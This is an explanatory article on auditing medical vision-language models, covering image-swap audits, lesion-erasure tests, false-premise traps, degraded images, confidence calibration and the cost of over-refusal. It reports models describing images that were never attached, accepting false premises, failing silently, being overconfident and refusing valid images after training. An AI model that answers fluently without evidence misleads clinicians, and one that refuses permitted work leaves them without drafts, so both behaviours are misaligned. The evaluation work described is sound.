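3. As an option, the tester trains a text-only model on the deleted questions and the benchmark's training set, then deletes whatever that model can answer as well.
4. The candidates answer the remaining questions with the images.

Running B-Clean on three models without the optional step cut MedXpertQA-MM from 2,000 expert-level medical questions to 514. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 41.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 77.8% to 52.3%. On the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options.

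A score below chance suggests that the cleaning removes too much. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one of them will be right on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³), so B-Clean would delete about half of a benchmark that had no leaks. It also keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, because every model gets those wrong without the image. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise against treating the cleaned scores as absolute. The method suits a hospital choosing between products, but it cannot show how well any one of them reads images.

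Cleaning the questions may also leave part of the problem unsolved. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of two open models and suggested that some answers come from patterns in the text and others from an internal representation of an image that does not exist. Better questions would help only with the answers that come from text patterns. The evidence is correlational, and they present the distinction as a hypothesis.

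### Why removing the image is not enough

The obvious test is to blank out the image and measure how far accuracy falls. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues did this with 60 questions from Italian medical examinations in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025). GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27.9 percentage points, while the drops for GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 ranged from 2.4 to 8.5 points. They read the large drop as a sign that GPT-4o depended most on the images, but they also report that the drop came largely from refusals to answer. Refusing may well be the right behaviour when there is no image, but it does not show how the model uses an image when it has one.

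A model's default answer also distorts the results. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) replaced X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat. With these substitutes, three models that did use real X-rays said "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding. The same behavior would leave them with a high score if 90% of the correct answers in a test were "no", so they would appear to ignore the image. If only 10% were "no", they would lose nearly all of their score and appear to depend heavily on the image.

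Asking question writers to make the image essential does not remove the problem either. *OpenMedReason* imposed that condition on its questions, yet models lose only about a quarter of their accuracy on the benchmark when the images are blank.

### The swap audit, step by step

Lotfinia and colleagues avoided these difficulties by replacing each X-ray with another real one and keeping the question the same. They audited eight systems that anyone can download. Five take both image and text. Two are *text-only controls*, language models that receive only the question, used to measure how well a model can do by guessing from the words. The last, built on an image encoder called RAD-DINO, receives only the image.

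The main test set contained 2,548 yes-or-no questions from three collections. In 452 of them, the finding was present and a radiologist had drawn a box around it. Another 1,400 were about findings present in 650 cases and absent in 750. The remaining 696 asked whether a sentence from a report, often with a deliberate error, described the X-ray correctly.

Each system first answered with the original X-ray. For the questions about findings, the auditors then made two swaps:

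- The *same-label swap* substitutes another patient's X-ray with the same correct answer. If the question is "Is pneumothorax present?" and the original shows one, so does the replacement.
- The *opposite-label swap* substitutes an X-ray for which the correct answer is reversed.

Three measures follow, all calculated on questions that the system answered correctly at the start. The *unrelated-image answer rate* (UAR) is the percentage of those answers that stay the same after the same-label swap. The *opposite-label flip rate* (OFR) is the percentage that change after the opposite-label swap. The *swap specificity premium* (SSP) is

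SSP = OFR − (100 − UAR)

The term in brackets is the percentage of answers that change only because the X-ray is from a different patient. Subtracting it leaves the percentage that change with the label. In the invented example below, each system started with 200 correct answers.

| Hypothetical system | Unchanged after same-label swap | UAR | Changed after opposite-label swap | OFR | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
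| Perfect reader | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Partial use of the image | 160 | 80 | 110 | 55 | 35 |
| Erratic | 170 | 85 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Always "yes" | 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A UAR of 100 can come from a perfect reader or from a program that ignores the image entirely, so it should not be quoted alone. For the partial user, the premium is 55 − (100 − 80) = 35. A simpler way to get the premium is to double the percentage of correct answers on the replacement X-rays and subtract 100. The partial user answered 160 + 110 = 270 of the 400 correctly, or 67.5%, which also gives 35. Tossing a coin would give a premium of about zero.

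The auditors set a rule for classifying the systems before running the opposite-label swap. A system "uses the image" if its premium is positive and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. It "ignores the image" if no answer changes under either swap. Any other system is "unstable".

| System | Input | UAR | OFR | Premium | Balanced accuracy where the image is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
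| RAD-DINO reference | Image only | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 66.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Both | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 63.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Both | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Both | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 61.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Both | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Both | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Text only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Text only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 43.3% |

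(Gemma's premium differs slightly from the formula because it covers only questions that the model answered in all three conditions.)

LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, said "yes" every time it gave an answer. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the image was replaced with one that had the same label as when the new image had the opposite label. The top four systems used the image, but after an opposite-label swap they kept about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong. Each of the eight systems fell into the same category as before on 1,380 questions about X-rays from a second hospital.

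Plain accuracy would have hidden much of this. Across all questions, the MedGemma text-only control scored 55.3%, ahead of LLaVA-Med (47.9%) and Mistral (46.6%), which both received the X-rays. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, the control scored 91.8% and beat Gemma, but always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. On the questions that needed the image, Gemma's balanced accuracy was 10.4 points higher than the control's.

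The averages also hide large differences between findings. For pneumonia and consolidation, the four image users changed between 66.7% and 91.6% of their correct answers after an opposite-label swap. For atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), three of the four changed fewer than 6%. A hospital that looked only at the overall premium would miss that a model's answers about atelectasis hardly depended on the X-ray.

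### Covering the finding, and asking radiologists

The auditors next blacked out the box that a radiologist had drawn around the finding. This changed 33.5% of MedGemma 1.5's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma's and 17.5% of Qwen's. Blacking out a rectangle of the same size elsewhere changed fewer of these answers, so the location mattered to some extent.

The controls give reason to doubt that the models mostly look in the wrong place. RAD-DINO has only the image to go on, yet covering the box changed only 6.3% of its correct answers. Two radiologists who read masked X-rays changed 38.4% and 13.3% of theirs. Evidence often extends beyond the box, and when two radiologists rated a sample of 120 boxes, they judged only 58 and 47 accurate. Covering a region is therefore a poor test of whether a model uses the image at all, though marked regions are still useful for checking individual answers.

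The same two radiologists also read 200 unaltered X-rays, half with the finding and half without. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. On the premium's scale, where coin-tossing is zero, that puts the radiologists at 72 and 64 and the best system at 46. These are more realistic yardsticks than 100. (The comparison was not quite even. The radiologists saw the X-rays at 512 by 512 pixels and the models at 224 by 224, far below the 896 that MedGemma's encoder normally takes.)

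Three radiologists read a separate set of 80 X-rays in which the finding was always present. Their majority answer was correct for 76.3% of the X-rays. The text-only control scored 83.8%, and LLaVA-Med, which always answered "yes", scored 100%. If a manufacturer claims that its model outperformed radiologists, a buyer should therefore ask how many of the test cases were normal.

Confidence did not separate the answers that depended on the marked region from those that didn't. Gemma assigned an average probability of 97.9% to correct answers that changed when the box was covered and 99.7% to those that didn't. For Qwen, the figures were 82.3% and 93.5%. The audit included no significance test of these differences, and an answer that the model only narrowly favored would change more easily when any part of the image was covered. Even so, high confidence does not show that an answer depends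 on the finding. The systems' average confidence in their wrong answers ranged from 80.7% to 98.0%.

### Closer matches between images

A random patient's X-ray may differ from the original in dozens of ways, so *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) uses *hard negatives* instead. For each question, software finds the most similar-looking image with a different answer. Across four small open models, swapping in these images lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones.

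The search rule may account for part of this striking contrast. An image's label is the answer to the question that came with that image, which may not be the question under test. For example, a brain scan with the question "Is there a tumour?" and the answer "no" could serve as the hard negative for a similar scan with the question "Is this an MRI?" and the answer "yes". The swap would then leave the correct answer unchanged, so even a perfect model's score would not drop. The similarity scores for the training pairs run up to 1.00, so some pairs may contain the same picture twice. Lotfinia and colleagues matched the label to the finding in the question, which makes their swaps easier to interpret even though the images are less alike.

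Zafar and colleagues also trained a model, CORAL, rewarding it for changing its answer when a hard negative replaced the image. CORAL was 6.7 points more accurate than the model it started from on 400 questions from four benchmarks, three of which also supplied training data. But they also report that CORAL gave the same answer 70% of the time when the image was scrambled, compared with 52% for the original model. A buyer should be wary of a manufacturer's claim that special training has made a model rely on the image, unless the claim is supported by a test that the training did not directly reward.

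Gu and colleagues tried the most demanding swap on closed models. For 40 of the journal questions, they found a new image that made one of the wrong options correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They interpret the fall as brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers. A more favorable interpretation is also possible, because GPT-5 must have followed the new image in many cases. If it had ignored the image, it would have repeated its old answers, 83.3% of which were now wrong, and scored at most 16.7% instead of 51.7%. The new images may also have been harder to read, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge.

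The closest match to the original image is a copy with only the finding removed. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) uses such copies to test nine recent closed models, among others. Three of the nine appear here with MedScope-4B, a small model trained on edited images.

| Model | Correct on images with the lesion | Claims a lesion after erasure | Claims a lesion on lesion-free images |
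|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% |

None of these models ignores the image entirely, since a model that did would claim a lesion equally often in all three conditions. But Gemini 4 Argon claimed a lesion more than four times as often on images whose lesion had been erased as on naturally lesion-free ones. It may have relied on other features that tend to accompany a lesion or reacted to traces left by the editing. MedScope's low rate shows that training can reduce the problem, although a model that has seen many edited images might also learn to recognize the edits.

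### What these tests can establish

A model may still use images even when a benchmark's wording gives away some of the answers. On the 175 journal questions, GPT-5 scored 37.7% from the text and 66.3% with the image, so it was exploiting the wording but also gaining a good deal from the image. A correct answer without the image also does not show that the model ignored the image when it had one, since the history and the X-ray may point to the same diagnosis. Asadi and colleagues state that they do not claim that models never use images.

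A positive premium does not prove that a model recognizes the finding, because swapping the image changes more than the label. Patients with a pneumothorax often have a chest drain, so a model that detects drains would change many of its answers correctly without recognizing a collapsed lung. Lotfinia and colleagues matched replacement images only on the finding in question. When they restricted the analysis to X-rays taken from the same direction, the image users' premiums remained positive, at 16.1 to 33.5, but this check does not control for drains or accompanying diseases.

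Label errors, by contrast, can make the models look worse than they are. The labels came from software that reads radiology reports, and the radiologists who looked at the X-rays did not always agree with the labels. If a replacement image is mislabelled, a model that reads it correctly loses credit, so label errors probably account for some of the missing flips.

The audit covered only open-weight models, so its results are weak evidence about closed commercial products. Two of the systems ran in altered form (Mistral compressed to 4 bits, LLaVA-Med converted to another software format), and the auditors did not compare either with its original implementation. The audit also used yes-or-no questions, whereas hospitals will mostly want drafted reports. The method generalizes better than the results. A buyer can run a swap on a closed product because it requires only the system's answers,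 and a tester can use it with drafted reports by checking each draft for one finding and recording it as present or absent.

### A minimum test for a buyer

A request such as "cough, ?pneumonia" hints at the diagnosis, so a model that drafts reports may get the diagnosis right without using the X-ray. An ordinary accuracy test can't detect this, but changing the X-ray while keeping the same request shows whether the draft depends on the image.

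A hospital could start with four urgent findings within the model's intended use. For each finding, it needs unpublished X-rays from its own archive, 100 that show the finding and 100 that do not. A radiologist should confirm each label by looking at the image rather than relying on the old report. For pneumothorax, the positive X-rays should include patients without chest drains, and the negative X-rays should include patients with them.

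| Test | What to run | What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Each X-ray with its own request | Sensitivity and specificity for each finding | Below the pass mark |
| Same-label swap | The same request with another patient's X-ray, same label | UAR | Many answers change |
| Opposite-label swap | The same request with an X-ray of the opposite label | OFR and premium | Premium near zero, or far below the radiologists' level |
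| Text-only control | The request alone, given to a language model | Balanced accuracy for each finding | Close to the product's baseline |
| Before-and-after pairs | About 30 patients, with the finding and after it has cleared, same request | Share of second drafts that drop the finding | Cleared findings persist |

The pairs of images taken before and after treatment are a rough substitute for images with the lesion edited out. Both images in a pair show the same patient and neither has editing traces, although treatment may have changed other things in the picture.

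The first three tests require 2,400 drafts. At 20 seconds each, checking them for a single finding takes about 13 hours. A language model could do the first pass if people check a sample of its verdicts. If the product gets 180 of the 200 original X-rays right for a finding, an OFR near 50% will have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

Each replacement X-ray should come from a patient of the same sex and similar age, and should be taken from the same direction as the original. If the product also reads earlier images or reports, the tester has to remove or replace those as well, since an old report can reveal the answer. The tester should do all of this in a test environment so that no mismatched draft enters a patient's record.

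The audit's rule, a premium reliably above zero, is too weak as a pass mark. Qwen met it even though it repeated more than half of its originally correct answers after the opposite-label swap had made them wrong. The performance of the hospital's own radiologists is a better standard. They can read the same X-rays without the requests, and their sensitivity plus specificity minus 100 gives a figure on the same scale as the premium. The hospital should apply this standard to each finding separately, because a model can do well on pneumonia even if its answers about atelectasis depend almost not at all on the X-ray.

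## Testing whether the system withholds an answer when the image is missing, altered or poor

The swap audit assumes that every image is good enough to answer the question. In a hospital, some are not, because an upload fails, a patient moves during the exposure or the archive sends another patient's file. A safe system then *withholds an answer* by refusing, asking for a valid image or stating that the input is inadequate. A fluent answer with no warning is a *silent failure*, and nothing in its wording will alert the radiologist.

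Asadi and colleagues found that leading models of late 2025 often described images that nobody had attached. A missing image is only the simplest fault, and the right response depends on the fault.

### The right response to each fault

| Input fault | Example | Right response | Best place to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed upload | The file is empty, corrupt or uniformly grey | Give no findings and ask for the image | Software check before the model |
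| Wrong patient | A genuine chest X-ray of somebody else | Stop and report the mismatch | Patient identifiers in the file and the request |
| Wrong body part | A knee X-ray arrives with a request for a chest report | Say what the image shows and ask for the right one | File data, then the model |
| Motion, noise or metal | Blurring hides the bases of the lungs | Report what is readable and name what is not, or ask for a repeat | A quality checker or the model |
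| Cropped anatomy | The top of the left lung lies outside the frame | Report the visible part and say that the rest needs another image | A quality checker or the model |
| Mirrored image | The heart appears on the right | Flag a possible reversal and name no side until someone has checked | Side marker, file data and the model |
| False premise | "How large is the left pneumothorax?" when it is on the right | Correct the premise | The model |

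The system should refuse to answer altogether only for the first three faults. A large pneumothorax can be visible on a blurred X-ray, so a system that refused every imperfect image would lose useful findings. The system should refer an image that appears mirrored to the radiographer, because a few people have their heart on the right. No model can detect from a single X-ray that it belongs to another patient. Testers should therefore write down the expected response to each faulty input before the test, including which findings remain readable.

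### Questions with a false premise

*MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the last row of the table. It uses 300 cases from four public sources of radiology images. Two radiologists annotated every case in parallel, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. A fourth radiologist, who was from another institution and had no part in building the test, took it to provide a human baseline.

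Each case has several variants, 2,556 in all. Some reword the question, and others cover the region of the image that holds the answer or show only that region. Two variants per case are *traps*, questions that assume something the image contradicts. Every variant has five options, and in a trap only option E is right. For example, one chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax at the top of the right lung, and the trap asks how large the left pneumothorax is. Option E says the premise is wrong. GPT-4o chose a size, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose E.

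The *silent-failure rate* is the share of traps on which the model chose anything other than E. A false premise about the type of scan does little harm compared with one about a bleed in the brain, so the radiologists sorted the cases into five tiers. Tier 1 covers questions such as which type of scan this is, and tier 5 covers time-critical findings that nobody should miss. The weighted rate counts the tiers 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 times:

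weighted rate = (1 × r₁ + 2 × r₂ + 3 × r₃ + 5 × r₄ + 8 × r₅) ÷ 19

Suppose a model's silent-failure rates across the five tiers are 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 20%. Their plain average is 10%. The weighted rate is (5 + 10 + 30 + 50 + 160) ÷ 19, or 13.4%, because the worst rate falls in the most dangerous tier. (The unweighted rate that Jiang and colleagues report pools all the traps. Since their tiers differ in size, this model would get 9.5% on their cases.)

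They tested 16 models that accept images. The table shows five of them with the independent radiologist.

| | Original questions correct | Silent failures, all traps | Silent failures, tier 5 | Weighted rate | Withheld when the key region was covered | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 95.3% | 5.8% | 12.2% | 9.3% | 86.5% | 83.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.7% | 22.0% | 28.4% | 25.2% | 41.7% | 69.2 |
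| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.0% | 22.3% | 24.3% | 26.6% | 13.5% | 66.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.0% | 37.2% | 51.4% | 42.6% | 28.1% | 63.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0% | 36.8% | 39.2% | 39.5% | 49.0% | 61.3 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 53.0% | 68.9% | 64.0% | 37.0% | 44.1 |

Accuracy on ordinary questions poorly predicts whether a model will reject false premises. Gemini 3 Flash answered more of the original questions correctly than Flash-Lite, yet it accepted far more false premises. The radiologist also accepted about one in eight false premises in tier 5, the most dangerous tier. Expecting a model to accept none is therefore unrealistic, although the tier has only 37 cases and the human figures come from one person.

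The trap rate should never be reported alone, because a model that refused every question would score zero. Two text-only models failed on 37.8% and 42.7% of the traps, and the better one did about as well as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with the images. But both text-only models got fewer than 5% of the original questions right, well below the 20% expected from guessing, presumably because they often chose the refusal there too.

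### What the composite score leaves out

To discourage such trade-offs, Jiang and colleagues combine three scores out of 100. *Capability* is the average accuracy on the original questions and three kinds of rewording. *Safety* is 100 minus the weighted silent-failure rate. *Grounding* is meant to show whether the model uses the right part of the image. The composite is their harmonic mean, 3 ÷ (1/C + 1/S + 1/G), which is pulled toward the lowest of the three. Scores of 90, 90 and 10 give about 25, compared with an ordinary average of 63. Claude Opus 4.7 scores 79.9, 74.8 and 57.3, for a composite of 69.2.

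The grounding score has a flaw that matters here. Let *a* be the accuracy when only the key region is visible, and *m* the share of cases in which the model rightly withholds an answer when that region is covered. The formula is

G = ½ × [(a − m + 50) + m] = ½ × (a + 50)

The *m* cancels out, so withholding an answer when the evidence is gone adds nothing to the composite. (The formula also caps the term in round brackets at 0 and 100, but none of the 16 models reached either limit.) Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite withheld an answer on 13.5% of the covered images and Claude Opus 4.7 on 41.7%, yet their grounding scores are 56.5 and 57.3. A flawless reader would get 75 for grounding and 90 overall, so the radiologist's 83.3 is only 6.7 points below the maximum. A buyer should read the covered-image column separately, because it shows the widest gap between the radiologist and the models. Even the best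 model, GPT-5.5, withheld an answer on only 49.0% of these images.

A smaller experiment on 80 of the cases covered the key region in three steps. GPT-5.5 chose the refusal in 2.5% of cases before any covering, then in 8.8%, 25.0% and 58.8% as more of the region was hidden. With the whole region hidden, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the refusal in 57.5% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 42.5%. All three models reacted to the loss of evidence, but each still gave a substantive answer in over 40% of cases when none of that evidence was visible.

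The audit did not include blank, mismatched or corrupt files, and it ran the models without their reasoning modes. All the companies in the table have since released newer models, so the audit's method is likely to stay useful longer than its scores.

### Blurred, noisy and cropped images

Motion and noise are more common in daily work than false premises. *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* (Cheng, Ong and colleagues, 2025) used brain MRI, chest X-ray and optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows a cross-section of the retina, with 200 images of each type, half normal and half diseased. The study added five faults to each image (noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping and rotation), in weak versions that left the image readable and strong versions meant to make a diagnosis impossible. The models included GPT-4o, two versions of Claude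 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2, MedGemma and BiomedCLIP, a contrastive model that returns only probabilities.

| Average result | Brain MRI | Retinal OCT | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 64.5% | 60.2% | 60.4% |
| Relative change with weak faults | −3.3% | −9.1% | −10.5% |
| Strongly distorted images flagged as poor | 19.4% | 12.8% | 11.5% |

The changes are relative to the starting accuracy, so a fall of 10.5% from 60.4% leaves about 54%. Random guessing would score 50% on these sets, so models this weak have little accuracy to lose, and a small fall is not good evidence that they cope well with poor images. BiomedCLIP started higher, with 76.0% accuracy on chest X-rays, and weak noise cut this to 46.6%.

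The low flagging rates are more worrying, but the averages combine very different faults. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5% of the MRI images with strong noise and none of those with strong rotation. A radiologist can turn a rotated image upright and read it, so answering may be reasonable in that case, but it is not reasonable when noise hides the anatomy.

Cheng and colleagues also used real photographs of the retina, including 100 that ophthalmologists had graded as unreadable. MedGemma flagged 78 of these, the best result. On partly obscured photographs, however, its specificity fell by 77.5% relative to clear ones, so it called many more healthy eyes diseased. A test that used only unreadable images would have missed this problem.

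Scoring can also hide good behaviour, as when Cheng and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. GPT-4o's sensitivity on chest X-rays with motion was 80.9% when the prompt demanded a one-word category and 33.1% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. They attribute such falls to refusals, which became more frequent with the second prompt, so some of the cases scored as missed disease were ones the model had declined to answer.

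A blurring test by Jiang and colleagues has the same problem. It kept the original answer as the only correct one, so a model that rightly declined to read a hopelessly blurred image would have been marked wrong. On the questions that needed the image, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.9% of the time with the original image, 4.1% after extreme blurring and 9.1% with no image. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model took the blur for evidence and was confidently wrong. That may be so, but these scores don't separate confident errors from refusals to answer.

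In *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese licensing examinations, GPT-5 models sometimes declined to answer when the figure was missing, while the other models almost never did. To show how the treatment of refusals affects the score, the benchmark reports the GPT-5 results in three ways: with refusals counted as errors, with the refused questions excluded, and with refusals replaced by the model's accuracy when forced to guess. A hospital can more simply record right, wrong and withheld answers in separate columns.

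### Supplied refusals and artificial edits

The false-premise test may make refusing too easy. It lists a refusal among five options, which indicates that refusing is allowed, while an ordinary request for a report doesn't mention refusing. The test could therefore underestimate how often a product that writes free text fails silently.

The prompt's format affects how often a model withholds an answer, though not always in the same direction. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 62.9% of one set of badly distorted MRI images when it could answer freely, but 5.1% when the prompt restricted its answer to a category. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) covered the main lesion in 200 skin images and asked MedGemma-4B for a diagnosis. The model gave one in 88% of cases, usually a common skin cancer. When the prompt told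 it to describe the image first, it withheld a diagnosis in 72%. These differences are large enough that results from one format do little to predict results from another. Tests should therefore use the product exactly as clinicians will, and the test prompt should mention refusal only if the real prompt does.

The other objection is that edits such as grey rectangles over the lungs are unrealistic, and a model might respond to the rectangle rather than to the missing evidence. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* meets this objection better than most. It replaces the lesion with plausible tissue. For comparison, it also makes an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and leaves the lesion intact. The key measure is the share of erased images on which the model says "absent" or refers the case, minus the same share for the control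 edits. A model that responds only to the presence of an edit scores zero, as does one that always gives the same answer. The nine closed models scored between 0.27 and 0.47, where 1 is perfect, so their answers did depend on the lesion, but much less than they should have.

Even this kind of edit can fail. Specialists accepted only 20 of the 36 erasures they reviewed. On those 20, the nine models still reported the erased finding 43.3% of the time, so leftover traces of the lesion are unlikely to explain all of these errors.

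None of the same nine models reported a finding on a blank image. This is encouraging after the results of late 2025, but it does not show that the models withheld an answer. Answering "no polyp" when the image is a grey rectangle is also a silent failure, and testers should count it as one, because a false all-clear could do more harm than an invented polyp.

A hospital can avoid most objections to artificial edits by testing the system on images with real faults. If the X-ray department keeps the images that its radiographers rejected and repeated, it already has blurred and cropped images, each with a better one of the same patient for comparison.

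### Confidence as a reason to withhold

Some inputs have no obvious fault but are too hard for the model. A system could give each answer a confidence score and withhold answers that score below a threshold. The score might come from the probabilities the model assigns to the words in its answer, from prompting the model to rate its confidence, or from generating the answer 20 times and counting how often the same one appears.

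A tester first needs to know whether the confidence scores match the system's accuracy. The usual measure is *expected calibration error*. The tester groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose 600 answers average 95% confidence and 75% are right, while another 400 average 70% confidence and 60% are right. The error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 percentage points.

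*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) found that all eight open models it tested on questions about medical images were overconfident. Qwen3-VL-32B was right 65.1% of the time, with an average confidence of 95.4%. Larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones. Platt scaling, a simple correction fitted to answers already known to be right or wrong, greatly reduced the calibration error. For medium-sized models that stated their own confidence on open-ended questions, the error fell from about 42 percentage points to 4.

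This correction lowers the confidence scores but keeps them in the same order, so it does not help the system choose which answers to withhold. AUROC measures the ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score no better than chance gets 0.5. Byun and colleagues improved the ranking by adding a signal meant to detect answers that do not rest on the image. AUROC rose by 5.3 points on average. For Qwen3-VL-8B on open-ended questions, with confidence estimated from repeated answers, it rose from 0.643 to 0.750, which means a wrong answer still outranks a right one in a quarter of right-wrong pairs.

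Raising the threshold lowers the error rate among the answers given, but it also withholds some correct answers. In the invented example below, a system would get 800 of 1,000 questions right if it answered them all.

| Confidence required | Answers given | Wrong | Error among answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 0 |
| 80% | 700 | 91 | 13% | 191 |
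| 95% | 300 | 24 | 8% | 524 |

In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) examined this trade-off in real models. They asked how many answers a hospital could accept without review while keeping 95% confidence that the error among them stayed below a set limit. Their method tries 100 thresholds on locally labelled questions, calculates a cautious upper bound on the error for each, and keeps the threshold that accepts the most answers with a bound within the set limit. They ran it on five open models and three sets of medical questions.

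With 1,000 labelled questions and an error limit of 20%, the best result covered 70.0% of one model's answers on SLAKE, a relatively easy dataset. With a limit of 10%, the best coverage was 26.9%. With a limit of 5%, no method could guarantee the limit for any answers from any model on any dataset. An error rate of 20% would be far too high for unreviewed medical answers, so these models' confidence scores cannot replace review by a radiologist.

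Their study also shows why a hospital should not adopt a round number as its threshold. With a fixed cut-off of 80% confidence, more than 20% of accepted answers were wrong in 12 of the 28 combinations of model, dataset and confidence score in which any answers were accepted. Choosing the threshold that looked right on the labelled questions, without a safety margin, failed in 14 of 36. Even the guaranteed thresholds apply only to new questions like the labelled ones, so a new scanner or a different mix of patients would require fresh labels.

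Some models have no usable confidence threshold for withholding answers. In *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026), a version of MedGemma trained by reinforcement learning gave full confidence to all 1,061 of its answers, and a version of Qwen did so for all but one. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, a recent commercial model, does better, but it was still wrong about one time in five when it was most confident on imaging tasks, according to *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026).

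High confidence may also not depend on the image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues replaced medical images with unrelated photographs and identified the answers that stayed the same. None of the confidence scores they had trained on the models' internal activity were lower for those answers than for the rest. A confidence threshold can remove some hard cases, but testers should not rely on it to catch a wrong or missing image.

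### The cost of refusing too often

Developers can directly train a model to withhold answers. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* paired each training question with its proper image and with three invalid ones: a blank, an image from another field, and a wrong image of the same kind, such as another chest X-ray. The correct output for an invalid image was to decline. The test questions came from ten fields, ranging from chest X-rays to scanned documents. The figures below are averages over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

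| Behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers despite a blank image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Answers despite an image from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Answers despite a wrong image of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Withholds an answer on a valid image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Training nearly eliminated the easy failures. Failures in the hardest case, a wrong image of the right kind, fell by only about a third, and the model now refused one valid image in seven. The refusal rate for valid images also varied unpredictably, from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs, and one run of another model, InternVL3-8B, refused 44.3%.

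Suppose a hospital with 30,000 chest X-rays a year installed such a model, and 30 of the X-rays belonged to the wrong patient. At these rates, the training would prevent about four readings of the wrong X-ray and leave about 3,700 additional valid X-rays without a draft. The comparison is rough, because the test covered many fields besides radiology, but it supports the complaint that a system which refuses too often is useless. If a radiologist would read the X-ray anyway, the hospital loses only the time a draft would have saved, though the harm is greater if staff learn to ignore the warnings.

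Instructions in the prompt worked even less well. When told to abstain if the image did not support an answer, the original model still answered 7.0% of invalid inputs and refused 38.0% of valid ones. When asked to judge first whether the image was suitable, it answered only 0.8% of invalid inputs but refused 71.4% of valid ones. Telling it to answer directly doubled the share of invalid inputs it answered, from 44.7% to 89.9%. *Dr. No* (2026), which tested general models, likewise found that rejecting uncertain answers worked mainly by making the models refuse more often, including on questions they could have answered.

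After training, a developer can still adjust how readily the model refuses to answer. In one run, making the first word of a refusal slightly less likely cut false refusals from 29.2% to 10.0%, but the share of invalid inputs that the model answered rose to 10.3%. A hospital should ask whether the product has such a setting, who controls it and which value the manufacturer used in its tests. Otherwise, a manufacturer could report the silent-failure rate at a strict setting and accuracy at a lenient one.

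### Checks before the image reaches the model

Many faults do not require the model's judgement at all. Jiang and colleagues recommend that ordinary software inspect the input first and return a fixed refusal if something is wrong. For a chest X-ray drafter, the checks could run in this order:

1. An image has arrived, and the file opens without errors.
2. The patient identifier and examination number match those in the request.
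3. The file data give the expected type of image, body part and view, and an age within the intended use.
4. The image has at least the minimum resolution.
5. The pixel values vary as they should. Their *entropy*, a measure of this variety, is zero for a uniformly grey image.

These checks require little computation and give the same result every time, and the system can name the exact fault when it refuses to answer. The second check is the only reliable defence against another patient's X-ray. But the checks depend on correct file data. If a radiographer opens the wrong patient's record before the exposure, every identifier will match even though the X-ray shows a different patient. Comparing the image with earlier X-rays in that record might reveal the error.

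Software that judges image quality can come next, as Cheng and colleagues suggest, but it faces the same trade-off as the model between refusing invalid inputs and answering valid ones. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, adding a separate program that compared the image with the question reduced the share of invalid inputs answered to 6.0%, about as low as one of the trained models. However, the program and model together refused or failed to answer 25.8% of valid inputs.

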